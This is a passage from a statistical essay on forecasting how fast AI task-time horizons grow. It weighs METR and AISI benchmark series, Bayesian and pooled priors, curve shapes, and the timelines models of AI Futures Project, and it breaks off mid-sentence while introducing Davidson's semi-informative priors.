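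Moore's law slowed over time, which is a reason not to assume a constant rate. *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density* recounts that the number of components per chip doubled every year at first, then every 18 months, then every two years. *The real cost of sequencing* describes such long trends as a series of S-curves, in which each new method speeds up, matures and is replaced by the next. The overall trend stays straight only while new methods keep arriving on time. If AI's growth rate halved as Moore's did, from 3.1 to 1.55 doublings a year at the start of 2027, the horizon would reach a working month in January 2028 instead of July 2027. It would reach 125 years in October 2034 instead of November 2030, a delay of about four years.

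## Can earlier AI benchmark series supply a prior?

Earlier measurements of AI systems are the most direct evidence about how fast AI improves. Forecasters can use them without assuming how compute translates into capability or judging which other technologies AI resembles. But published growth rates run from 0.6 to more than 5 doublings a year, and forecasters have to decide how closely the next two years will resemble any of them. Depending on that decision, the older evidence can get about 10% of the weight or nearly 90% when it is combined with data from the five models of 2025.

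### The measured doubling times

Most of the series come from METR. Using its data on models from 2019 to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimate that time horizons doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks, mostly in other fields. Many benchmarks have only a published overall score. For those, METR assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as on its own tasks, and calculated the horizon that would produce that score. METR calls any single result fairly noisy.

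The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a separate series on hacking tasks such as reverse engineering. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports horizons at 80% success and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

| Series | Measured by | Doubling time | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks, 2019 to early 2025 | Kwa and colleagues | 207 days | 1.8 |
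| Software tasks, 2019 to late 2025 | METR | 196.5 days | 1.9 |
| Software tasks, since 2023 | METR | 130.8 days | 2.8 |
| Software tasks, since 2024 | METR | 88.6 days | 4.1 |
| Software tasks, since late 2024, 80% success | AISI, from METR's data | 4.2 months | 2.9 |
| Hacking tasks, estimate of November 2025 | AISI | 8 months | 1.5 |
| Hacking tasks, estimate of February 2026 | AISI | 4.7 months | 2.6 |
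| Fixing real software issues (SWE-bench Verified) | Kwa and colleagues | about 70 days | 5.2 |
| Competition mathematics (Mock AIME) | METR | about 3 months | 4.0 |
| Tesla's self-driving software | METR | about 20 months | 0.6 |

These ten measurements are not independent. METR's January fits are nested, so the models since 2024 appear in all three. The full series also reuses old-suite horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because METR didn't run those models on the new tasks. A chart by Dror Poleg, which covers 26 models through April 2026, shows doubling times from METR's later fits of about 188 days for all years and 129 days since 2023. Neither the March correction nor the newer models changed those two figures much.

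Some of the differences come from the success rate used to define the time horizon. METR's data give a doubling time of 2.9 months since 2024 at 50% success, but 4.2 months since late 2024 at 80%. Over the longer period, Kwa and colleagues found almost no difference between the two success rates (207 days against 204). The gap is therefore recent and may be partly noise in the newest 50% horizons. A commenter on the forum post *METR Time Horizons* points out that Claude Opus 4.6 looks like a jump at 50% but lies on a straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2 at 80%.

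Measured growth also depends on how human task times are estimated. For SWE-bench Verified, annotators estimated how long each task would take an engineer who already knew the code. Kwa and colleagues found that these estimates were too low mainly for the easiest tasks, which lowers the horizons of weak models and makes growth look faster. Over 2024, METR's own tasks gave a doubling time of 143 days, twice as long as the one from SWE-bench Verified.

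AISI's estimate fell from 8 months to 4.7 within a quarter. Leaving out any single model gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the newer estimate doesn't depend on one release. But the next two models that AISI reported, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above even the new trend. Mythos Preview solved all six of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, so AISI can't say how far above the trend it was.

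### Newer figures from inside the companies

The most recent numbers are for research work rather than benchmark tasks. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

We can turn these into growth rates by drawing METR's S-shaped curve through the two points for each month, with each group of tasks at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale:

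| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.4 |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 0.6 |

The two rates differ because the agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones, which made the October curve flatter. Each curve is based on only two points, and the 80% horizons are far below two hours, where the data begin. Still, 16 minutes agrees with Naam's estimate, and the slow rate fits his argument that reliable performance on real research lags far behind the benchmark extrapolations. OpenAI also warned that staff may have given the agents different work as the agents got better, according to a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

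The same report gives a newer rate for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On OpenAI's internal version, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024.

The index's rate of 16.4 points a year has to be converted to doublings before it can serve as a prior on b. Since late 2024, METR's 80% horizon has grown by 2.9 doublings a year while the index has gained 14 points a year. One doubling then corresponds to 4.9 points, and 16.4 points a year to 3.3 doublings a year. The level of this estimate comes entirely from METR's trend. The index adds only the ratio of 16.4 to 14, or growth about 17% faster than before, and using that ratio assumes that OpenAI's version of the index matches Epoch's.

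Benchmarks also tend to cover what AI is getting good at. METR suspects that people build benchmarks in fields where progress is likely in the following months. Epoch AI looked for a recent speed-up and found one on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. It found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a test that recent training has not focused on, though that test has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. A prior from these series suits a milestone defined on METR's tasks better than a milestone about office work in general.

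### How METR extrapolated in 2025

Kwa and colleagues used their own series, without an explicit prior, to forecast when the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours). For each source of error, they altered the data 10,000 times, refitted the line each time, and recorded the date on which it reached that length.

Some of the alterations resampled the tasks, attempts or models with replacement, to simulate collecting a different sample. Others multiplied every human completion time by a random factor, drawn to match the observed spread between people. Another set changed how the analysis weighted tasks and how strongly it penalised steep success curves.

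The dates centred on mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The paper's discussion gives that interval as mid-2028 to mid-2030, but its introduction gives the end as mid-2031, which doesn't fit a width of two years.

The interval is that narrow because it was calculated on the assumption that one line describes the whole period. Across the altered data sets, the horizon hardly ever took more than eight months to double. Kwa and colleagues say that most of their uncertainty is about future changes to the trend and whether the tasks represent real work, and the interval leaves out both.

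They also tried the faster trend of 2024–2025. That brought the date forward to 2027 or even late 2026, but they had little confidence in it because the trend was based on only seven frontier models. The paper doesn't combine the two estimates, but this can be done with a prior that gives the longer series partial weight.

### Using the old posterior as the new prior

In a Bayesian analysis, the posterior from earlier data becomes the prior for later data. If a forecaster believes that the models of 2025 continue the earlier trend, the simplest approach is to use the posterior from the earlier models unchanged as the prior.

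The interval of 166 to 240 days per doubling is 1.52 to 2.20 doublings a year, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.17 around 1.76. The slope for the five models is 3.10 doublings a year, with a standard error of 0.53, so the weighting formula gives the prior 90% of the weight, and the posterior mean is 1.89. At that rate, the horizon reaches a working month in July 2028.

This calculation counts Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 twice, because they are among the five models and are also included in the 207-day trend. We have to remove them from either the trend or the group of five.

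Taking them out of the new data is easy but discards useful information. The slope through the three remaining models is 3.18, nearly the same as before, but they cover only half a year. If the scatter stays at 0.31, the standard error rises to 0.85 and the prior's weight rises to 96%.

Removing the two models from the old series loses much less information, because most of its information about the slope comes from GPT-2 and GPT-3, which remain and are far from the average date. The proper method is to refit the old line without the two models. A rough check uses two horizons from METR's older suite, 2 seconds for GPT-2 in February 2019 and 8.5 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4. That is 8.0 doublings in 4.7 years, or 1.7 a year. A prior centred on 1.7 with a standard deviation of 0.2 is a reasonable stand-in for the refitted line. Combined with all five models, this prior has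 87% of the weight and gives a posterior mean of 1.88 doublings a year.

The date is still July 2028, so the double counting made little difference here. METR's January fit to the whole series, which counts each model once, gives almost the same rate, 1.86.

### When the overlap is larger

METR's fit since 2023 would make a more tempting prior because it is recent. It is also more dangerous, because it contains most of the five models. Its rate is 2.79 doublings a year with a standard deviation of 0.29. For normal distributions, we can subtract the shared evidence:

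remaining precision = 1/s² − 1/se²

remaining centre = (m/s² − b̂/se²) ÷ remaining precision

Here m and s are the centre and standard deviation of the old result, and b̂ and se are the estimate and standard error from the data it shares with the new set. If all five models are in METR's fit, the remaining precision is 11.7 − 3.6 = 8.1, so the prior is centred on 2.66 with a standard deviation of 0.35.

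Updating this prior on the five models returns 2.79 and 0.29, exactly METR's own fit. That is the right answer, since the five models were in it from the start. A forecaster who skips the subtraction gets 2.86 and 0.26 instead. (The subtraction treats both errors as the same kind. METR's interval comes from redrawing tasks, while the five-model standard error comes from scatter around the line, so the result is approximate.)

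Double counting mainly creates false confidence. In the extreme case, someone uses the five-model result as a prior and then updates it on the same five models. The growth rate stays at 3.10, but its standard error falls from 0.53 to 0.37, as if there were ten models. The 80% range for the working-month milestone shrinks from nine months to six.

This is easy to do by accident because the same measurements appear in many places. Epoch AI's data page, also called *METR Time Horizons*, takes its horizons directly from METR, and so does Poleg's chart. The same doubling time on three websites may therefore come from a single set of measurements.

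### Discounting old data with a power prior

Carrying the old result forward whole assumes that a model from 2019 tells us as much about the current growth rate as one from 2025. A power prior relaxes this by raising the likelihood of the old data to a power α between 0 and 1:

prior ∝ (likelihood of the old data)^α

The exponent of a normal likelihood is −(b − m)²/2s². Raising the likelihood to the power α multiplies that exponent by α, which leaves the centre at m and changes the variance from s² to s²/α. When α is 0.25, the old data carry a quarter as much information, and the standard deviation doubles.

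The table applies several powers to the series with the overlap removed (centre 1.7, standard deviation 0.2).

| Power α | Prior standard deviation | Prior weight | Posterior mean growth rate | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 87% | 1.88 | July 2028 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 78% | 2.01 | May 2028 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 41% | 2.52 | November 2027 |
| 0.02 | 1.41 | 12% | 2.93 | August 2027 |
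| 0 | flat | 0% | 3.10 | July 2027 |

The forecast date is most sensitive to the old series' weight when that weight is low. Cutting it from full to half makes the milestone only two months earlier. The old series is so precise that we have to reduce its weight by a factor of about seven before the five models count as much as it does.

METR's choice of window is implicitly a choice of power prior. Fitting the trend only to models since 2024 gives earlier models a power of zero, and fitting it to all models since 2019 gives them a power of one. Very few people think earlier models are either irrelevant or as relevant as recent ones. A forecaster who thinks models from 2022 are somewhat relevant should use a power in between, and could also reduce the power with age, since a single power discounts GPT-4 as heavily as GPT-2.

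We could choose the power that makes the gap between the old and new rates least surprising. The gap is 1.40 doublings a year, and the five-model error explains only part of it. The best-fitting power is about 0.02, which gives the prior 14% of the weight. But this estimate rests on a single comparison between two slopes, and the gap could easily have been half or twice as large by chance.

Specific reasons are more useful than a formula. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, which is a reason to discount models whose horizons were passing through that range. A change of task suite is another reason. A forecaster without such a reason should stay near one.

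### Pooling several series

Partial pooling replaces the arbitrary power with evidence from other series. It assumes that each series has its own true growth rate, and that these rates scatter around a common average:

true rate of series j ~ normal(μ, τ²)

Here μ is the average growth rate across series, and τ is the spread of those rates. The observed spread determines the prior's width. If the series grow at nearly the same rate, τ is small, and a new series should probably grow at that rate too. If their rates differ a lot, τ is large, and they are little help in predicting the growth of a new one.

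We can illustrate this with four rates: 1.7 for METR's older software series, 2.55 for AISI's hacking tasks, 4.0 for competition mathematics and 0.6 for self-driving. We then treat the 2025 models as a fifth series drawn from the same population.

1. The average of the four rates is 2.21, the estimate of μ.
2. Their standard deviation is 1.43, the estimate of τ. (It includes some measurement error, so it is slightly too large.)
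3. The average is uncertain too. With four series, this multiplies the variance by 1 + 1/4, and the prior's standard deviation becomes 1.60.
4. The weighting formula gives this prior 0.278 ÷ (0.278 + 2.57) = 10% of the weight.

The posterior mean is 3.01, and the milestone stays in July 2027. Leaving out cars, which arguably don't belong in a forecast about software, raises the average to 2.75 and the prior's weight to 13%. The date remains July 2027 because the prior is wide, so the choice of series has little effect on the forecast.

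However, four series are too few to estimate τ precisely. The usual 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 5.3. Even at 0.8, the prior would get only 25% of the weight, so we can be fairly confident that other benchmarks should not dominate this forecast.

Earlier benchmark series should count for more where data are scarcer. Suppose a new benchmark has results for three models released within a few months, and its slope has a standard error of 3 doublings a year. The same prior then gets 78% of the weight. If the raw slope were 9 doublings a year, partial pooling would reduce it to 3.7, which is a far better forecast and requires only looking at other benchmarks.

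Several benchmarks test the same models, which makes them less informative than their number suggests. A new training method that lifts Claude on METR's tasks probably lifts it on AISI's too. If departures from the average have a correlation of ρ between any two of n series, the series tell us as much about the average as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Four series with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.6. The shared part doesn't show up in the spread, because it moves all the rates together, so a careful forecaster would make the prior wider than the spread alone suggests.

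The old posterior and the pooled prior use much the same history, but the old posterior gets 87% of the weight and the pooled prior 10%, because they make different assumptions about 2025. The old posterior assumes that all models lie on one line, so the only uncertainty is in how well we have measured its slope (0.2). With the pooled prior, the recent pace is related to the earlier one but may differ from it as much as one benchmark differs from another (1.4). No formula can choose between these assumptions, but forecasts for 2026 give some indication of which has worked better.

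### How the long trend did in 2026

Cotra's January forecast for the end of 2026 had a median of 24 hours, close to the long trend. It is a good test because she published a whole distribution before the results came in. By March her guess was over 100 hours. Counting from Claude Opus 4.5, that raised the implied growth rate from 2.0 to at least 3.8 doublings a year. The new rate was about two and a half standard deviations above the old median, based on the width of her January range.

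The measurement that prompted the change, 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, accounts for only part of it. If we take the 12 hours at face value and continue at her January rate, the horizon reaches 41 hours by the end of the year. Reaching 100 hours by then also requires faster growth after the measurement, about 3.4 doublings a year.

The forum version of Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* gives her further reasons. The suite had 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Agents had written a web browser and a C compiler from precise specifications, work that would take a person weeks or months. She also argues that month-long projects split into separate pieces more easily than day-long ones, so horizons might grow faster once AI can handle the pieces. None of this can be included in a regression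 on horizons, but it may well be better evidence than the 12-hour estimate.

METR's older suite can't show whether either forecast came true, because both of Cotra's numbers are above 16 hours and METR warns about values that high. It added the warning on 8 May, the day it added Claude Mythos Preview. At the long-run rate, the horizon would not have reached 16 hours until around the start of October. Measurements below 16 hours are also imprecise. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) puts the error at roughly a factor of two in each direction, and more for Opus 4.5. It says it has "no idea" whether that model's true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, a difference of nearly six months of progress at the long-run rate.

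Other forecasts from long series also turned out too slow. One used data from 2019 to April 2026 to predict the time horizon of models that must answer without first writing out their reasoning. Its median prediction was that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* put the horizon of OpenAI's new model at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The model's score was close to the test's ceiling, but even the low end of the full range, 8 minutes, is above the 7 minutes forecast for 2028.

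The forum post *METR Time Horizons* expected a slowdown, which could still come in 2027. So far, METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has nearly doubled suggests the opposite, though the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast by comparison. Readers can't check the estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

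These misses are all in the same direction, but they aren't independent. They reflect the same few strong models, and people are more likely to write about a forecast that failed than one that came true. On real research tasks at 80% reliability, the long trend may even have been too fast.

The record therefore gives more reason to widen the long-trend prior than to move its centre. That prior has a centre of 1.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2, which makes both Cotra's revised rate of 3.8 and the rate of 0.6 from OpenAI's research tasks practically impossible. Under the pooled prior, each is about one standard deviation from the centre.

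## Which parts of the forecast do the data leave to judgement?

Every forecast so far has extended a straight line on a logarithmic scale, using priors on its slope. A forecaster also has to decide whether the line will bend, whether it has a ceiling and which point on it counts as the milestone. The measurements provide much less information about these choices than about the slope, so the choices still depend mostly on priors.

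### Can five models show a bend?

The simplest way to let the line bend is to add a squared term:

log2(horizon) = a + b × time + c × time² + error

The growth rate then changes by 2c every year. If c is positive, growth is superexponential, meaning each doubling takes less time than the last. If c is negative, growth slows.

A least-squares fit to the five models of 2025 has the growth rate falling by 4.0 doublings a year each year, with a standard error of 5.1. On the best-fitting curve, the horizon peaks at about seven hours in April 2026 and then falls. Hardly anyone would forecast that fall, and the data don't require it. If the change in the growth rate is one standard error higher, growth speeds up by 1.2 doublings a year each year, and the horizon reaches a working month (167 hours) in January 2027.

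Suppose a forecaster's prior on this yearly change is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, so that a rate of 3.1 could easily become 2.1 or 4.1 a year later. The weighting formula gives this prior 5.1² ÷ (5.1² + 1²) = 96% of the weight, compared with 22% for a prior on the slope with the same standard deviation.

Doubling the period observed to 18 months would give 32 times as much information about the bend and cut the prior's weight to about 45%. This is because information about the bend grows with roughly the fifth power of the period, compared with the cube for the slope, if models are evenly spaced and errors are independent. The calculation also assumes that the newest models can still be measured accurately, which is doubtful near the ceiling of METR's suite.

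### Four curves through the same results

METR's full results contain many more models and attempts than the five-model example, but they don't settle the shape either. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed them with item response theory, a method for grading exams whose questions differ in difficulty. Each AI system has an ability θ. Each task has a difficulty d and a discrimination a, which is how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones:

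probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

METR's own curve treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. Moss lets difficulty rise with the logarithm of the time a human takes, and adds a random amount for each task. Moss's model estimates difficulties and abilities together, and assumes that ability follows one of four curves over time.

| Trend in ability | One-month tasks, mean date (95% interval) | 125-year tasks, mean date (95% interval) |
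|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential horizon) | September 2028 (March 2028–May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031–October 2033) |
| Quadratic (accelerating) | November 2027 (March 2027–October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028–March 2032) |
| Power law (can bend either way) | January 2028 (May 2027–January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028–January 2033) |
| Saturating (levels off) | Almost never | Almost never |

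Moss estimated how well each curve would predict results left out of the fit. The scores differ by at most about six points, which he treats as a tie. He writes of the choice between shapes, "Your priors rule here." The straight line and the quadratic give dates 10 months apart for one-month tasks and 31 months apart for 125-year tasks.

(These dates are best compared with each other. Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months would take Claude Opus 4.5's horizon to 167 hours in September 2027, a year before his straight-line date. Counting a month as about 730 calendar hours would explain most of the difference.)

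Moss also tried a curve on which the horizon becomes infinite at a particular date. The posterior for that date was almost the same as the prior, so a forecaster who reported the posterior as a finding would be repeating the original assumption.

He didn't test how sensitive the results were to his priors, but he expected the priors to have little effect because there is a lot of data. That is plausible for the tasks' difficulties and the systems' abilities, which thousands of attempts help to determine. It is fairly plausible for the slope too. His 95% interval for the doubling time, 3.7 to 5.1 months, implies a standard deviation of about 0.23 doublings a year. If a slope prior were combined with an estimate that precise, a prior with a standard deviation of 1 would get only 5% of the weight, but the tight prior, with a standard deviation of 0.25, would get 45%.

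The data are unlikely to determine the bend, the ceiling or the date of a singularity. More attempts at the same tasks measure each system's ability more precisely, but estimating the shape of the growth curve requires more systems over a longer period.

A METR researcher replied that including models back to 2019 would probably favour a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law. When Moss then refitted the curves to all the models, their scores were even closer, within about three points of each other, and the older models produced a visible kink that a single smooth curve does not fit well.

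A reader later fitted a line that bends once, in early 2024, and is more than seven times as steep afterwards. When the reader combined the bent and straight lines to get the best predictions, the bent one received 64% of the weight, although the two fitted almost equally well. A forecaster who accepts the bend still has to judge whether another is coming.

### Where would growth level off?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) that the data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They used results for 15 frontier models on METR's older suite, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025.

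Their simpler model is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts out exponential, passes an inflection point and levels off. They fitted it by least squares without priors, which put the inflection point on 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

That comparison favours the sigmoid, because Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, whereas METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the test isn't fair. A mean squared error of 27 means a typical error of about five minutes, which is 150 times GPT-2's two-second horizon but only a few per cent of GPT-5's. Fitting in minutes therefore lets the newest models determine almost the whole fit. It also treats their horizons as very precise, although METR's interval for GPT-5 is six hours wide.

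A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which the fitted curve places in early June 2025. On the older suite, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes in August, so the frontier in early June was at about 114 minutes. That implies a ceiling of about 3.8 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five days after the last model in the fit, reached 4.8 hours on the same suite, above that ceiling.

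Each new record rules out sigmoids with ceilings below it, but one with a higher ceiling could still fit the data. A forecaster can therefore always move the predicted plateau higher and later.

### What the sigmoid's priors imply

Priors enter the second model, which separates the abilities of the underlying language model from the gains due to training it to reason:

horizon = γ1 × base × (1 + γ2 × reasoning)

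Base and reasoning are both sigmoid functions of the release date, and γ1 and γ2 set how much each contributes. Ge and colleagues give every parameter a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation 10, restrict some to positive values, and call these priors weakly informative. The fit puts the base inflection in November 2024 and the reasoning inflection on 6 June 2026. The resulting forecast separates from METR's exponential in early July 2026.

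To see what the priors imply about the inflection date, write the reasoning sigmoid's exponent as θ1 × date + θ2. The inflection comes where this is zero, at

date = −θ2 ÷ θ1

Both parameters have the same prior standard deviation, so the 10 cancels. The ratio has a Cauchy distribution, the two-sided version of the half-Cauchy. Its centre is whichever date counts as zero, and half its probability lies within one unit of time on either side. The prior on the inflection therefore depends on how the software measures dates, which the paper's description of the model leaves open. Two common choices give quite different results:

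| How dates are measured | Middle half of the prior on the inflection | Prior chance that it comes after 6 June 2026 | Median growth rate long before it (doublings a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years since the start of 2019 | Start of 2018 to start of 2020 | 4% | 9.7 |
| Standard deviations from the average release date | Early 2022 to late 2025 | 21% | about 5 |

If the dates were in days, half the prior probability would fall within a day of the starting date. In years, the prior favours an inflection around 2019, before reasoning models existed, and growth several times faster than METR has measured, even though a standard deviation of 10 sounds vague.

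Neither version of the prior favours a late plateau, so the prior doesn't explain the June 2026 estimate. The choice of sigmoids matters more, because every curve the model can produce levels off eventually. The posterior chance of a plateau is therefore 100% whatever the data show. Ge and colleagues write that their model assumes progress will plateau unless there is another breakthrough, and they leave it to people who know the field to judge how likely a breakthrough is.

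They also prove that a product of sigmoids with evenly spaced inflections grows roughly exponentially until the last inflection. If each sigmoid represents a breakthrough, data from before that point look much the same whether breakthroughs are about to end or will continue for decades.

The second model makes a prediction that later measurements can test. After June 2026 its reasoning part can at most double, and its base part is already past its inflection, so the horizon should little more than double after that date. Extending the 207-day trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a horizon of about five hours in early July 2026, when the two forecasts separate, so the ceiling would be around ten hours. Claude Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of 12 hours in February, though that estimate used the newer suite and its interval has a lower bound of 5.3 hours.

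METR's November update, as Newsroom America summarises it, shows no plateau so far on tasks that a computer can score. The evidence is weaker for real research tasks, where Naam finds much slower growth.

### Does each doubling get easier?

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) lets users adjust the bend. The group, which also wrote *AI 2027*, forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that could replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. The model extends METR's trend and adjusts it for changes in compute, research staff and AI's own contribution to research. The group bases some settings on data and describes the rest as intuitive guesses.

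One setting is the present doubling time. Another is how much easier or harder each further doubling gets. We can see the effect of the second one in a simplified version. If the next doubling takes D and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, then n doublings take

D × (1 − r^n) ÷ (1 − r)

If r is below 1, this total stays finite even for infinitely many doublings. It approaches D ÷ (1 − r), and at that point the horizon is infinite. The table applies the formula to the five-model example, starting from Claude Opus 4.5 with a doubling time of 118 days. (The AI Futures model applies its setting to effective compute instead of calendar time, so these are not its forecasts.)

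| Each doubling takes | One working month | 125 working years | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time | March 2027 | June 2028 | February 2029 |
| 5% less time | May 2027 | June 2029 | May 2032 |
| The same time | July 2027 | November 2030 | Never |
| 10% more time | November 2027 | November 2036 | Never |

The dates for a working month are all within eight months of each other, but those for 125 working years are spread over more than eight years. Five models are too few to show which row is right, because the horizon doubled only 2.4 times between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and even in the first row the doubling time would have shortened by only 22% over that period.

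The argument for a value below 1 is mostly theoretical. It starts from Kwa and colleagues' point about infinite horizons, which an exponential never reaches. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, adds that someone who insists on an exponential has to interpret the horizon differently, because on the usual interpretation people would always remain better at sufficiently long tasks.

This argument supports acceleration at some point, but it doesn't show whether acceleration has started or how strong it will be. Growth could stay exponential through the 2030s and then jump. Kokotajlo allows for such a jump, but says that uncertainty about its date should still make the probability rise smoothly over time.

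In December 2025 Kokotajlo leaned against treating the faster pace since 2024 as evidence of superexponential growth, because other benchmarks that nobody expects to be superexponential had sped up as well. He also found it plausible that the speed-up came from a temporary surge in reinforcement learning, as *METR Time Horizons* argues.

### The criticism of AI 2027 and the reply

A critic who blogs as titotal had argued that the accelerating curve in the earlier model behind AI 2027 had little support in theory or data and did much to determine the result. The formula above shows why such a curve affects the result so much. The date when the horizon becomes infinite depends only on D and r, so for a given present doubling time, it is the same whether today's horizon is five minutes or five hours.

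The forecasters conceded several points and awarded titotal $500 under their bounty scheme for errors. They agreed they should have explained that even their "exponential" case accelerates because AI speeds up research in the model. They also agreed they could plausibly drop RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, from another version of the forecast. They didn't agree that the model was too complicated, because they think a forecast should include a best guess about every factor that matters.

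Leaving out a factor is still a judgement, because a model without a setting for r is equivalent to one with r set to 1. But a more complicated model can make it harder to see which guess drives the forecast, so changing one setting at a time is a useful check.

- In the AI 2027 model, with the other settings at their medians, superexponential growth gives a superhuman coder in January 2027. Exponential growth gives September 2028.
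- With Kokotajlo's December 2025 settings in the newer model, switching to exponential growth delays the automated coder by five years, to 2034. If the doubling time is also cut to four months, the date is 2030.
- A reader who set the public version of the newer model to exponential growth got 2042. Another found that the range of values for this setting could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

The size of the effect depends on the other guesses. The bend has less time to matter if the present doubling time is shorter, and more if the milestone is further away.

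New data did change the group's forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the median estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for his colleague Eli Lifland. The implied growth rate rose from 2.2 doublings a year to 3.0 and 2.7, respectively. Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

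AI Futures Project reports that replacing the AI 2027 model delayed the median forecast for full coding automation by three to five years, more because of improvements to the model than because of new evidence. In the five-year comparison, about two years came from assuming that AI helps less with research before it can do all the coding. Slower growth in compute and staff, counting experiments as a separate input, and revised parameter estimates each added one year. A standard error on METR's slope would not have included most of this uncertainty.

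### Which point counts as the milestone?

Even if forecasters agreed on the curve, they would still have to choose which point on it marks the capability they are forecasting. A second reason for Kokotajlo's shift to mid-2028 was that he lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months of growth at his new rate.

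Moss notes that the 80% horizon can mean 80% success on a task of average difficulty for its length or on a randomly chosen task of that length. The second is harder to achieve, because unusually hard tasks lower the success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, he gets 21 minutes by the first definition and 0.8 minutes by the second, while METR had published about 15 minutes. On the straight-line trend, switching from the first definition to the second moves the forecast date for 80% success on 125-year tasks from December 2032 to August 2034.

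The METR researcher who replied to Moss thinks METR's method is closer to the second definition. But for the newest model in the analysis, METR's figure was 42 minutes and Moss's was about 5, a gap of about three doublings. A statistician who works with METR had built another Bayesian version and got 80% horizons about twice METR's for recent models. He suspects his results differ from Moss's because of how each analysis treats tasks whose human times were estimated rather than measured. Errors in those estimates make tasks of the same length look more varied in difficulty, which lowers the 80% horizon.

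The forecasters have since tried to rely less on horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call it unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. Their simplest version assumes that the gain (uplift minus 1) grows exponentially:

months to go = doubling time × log2((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

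Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 now, a required uplift of 20, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift's excess over 1. These give 5 × log2(19) = 21 months from August 2026, or May 2028. An uplift target is easier to interpret than a task length, but the present value is still uncertain. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, which would move the date to spring 2030. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at 4 in an April survey, which would move it to September 2027.

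The group also tried extrapolating AI companies' revenue. The horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the settings for all three methods, and they acknowledge that their existing views may have influenced those choices, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be.

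By November the forecast dates had moved again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Their main new evidence was METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. The forecasters were looking at the same developments, but their methods give dates more than a year apart. Extrapolating AI's skill at choosing research directions gives July or September 2027, and extrapolating staff's reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. The full model, restricted to simulations that match the recent acceleration, has a median of February 2027.

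### When the only datum is "not yet"

For some questions there is no trend to fit, and we know only that an event hasn't happened. Tom Davidson developed a framework for this case, called semi-informative priors, in a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He treats each year of AI research as a trial that could produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. All the trials so far have failed.

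The forecaster chooses two numbers. The first-trial probability, p1, is the chance of success in the first year. The number of virtual successes, v, is how firmly the forecaster holds that belief, expressed as imaginary successes seen beforehand. After n failures,

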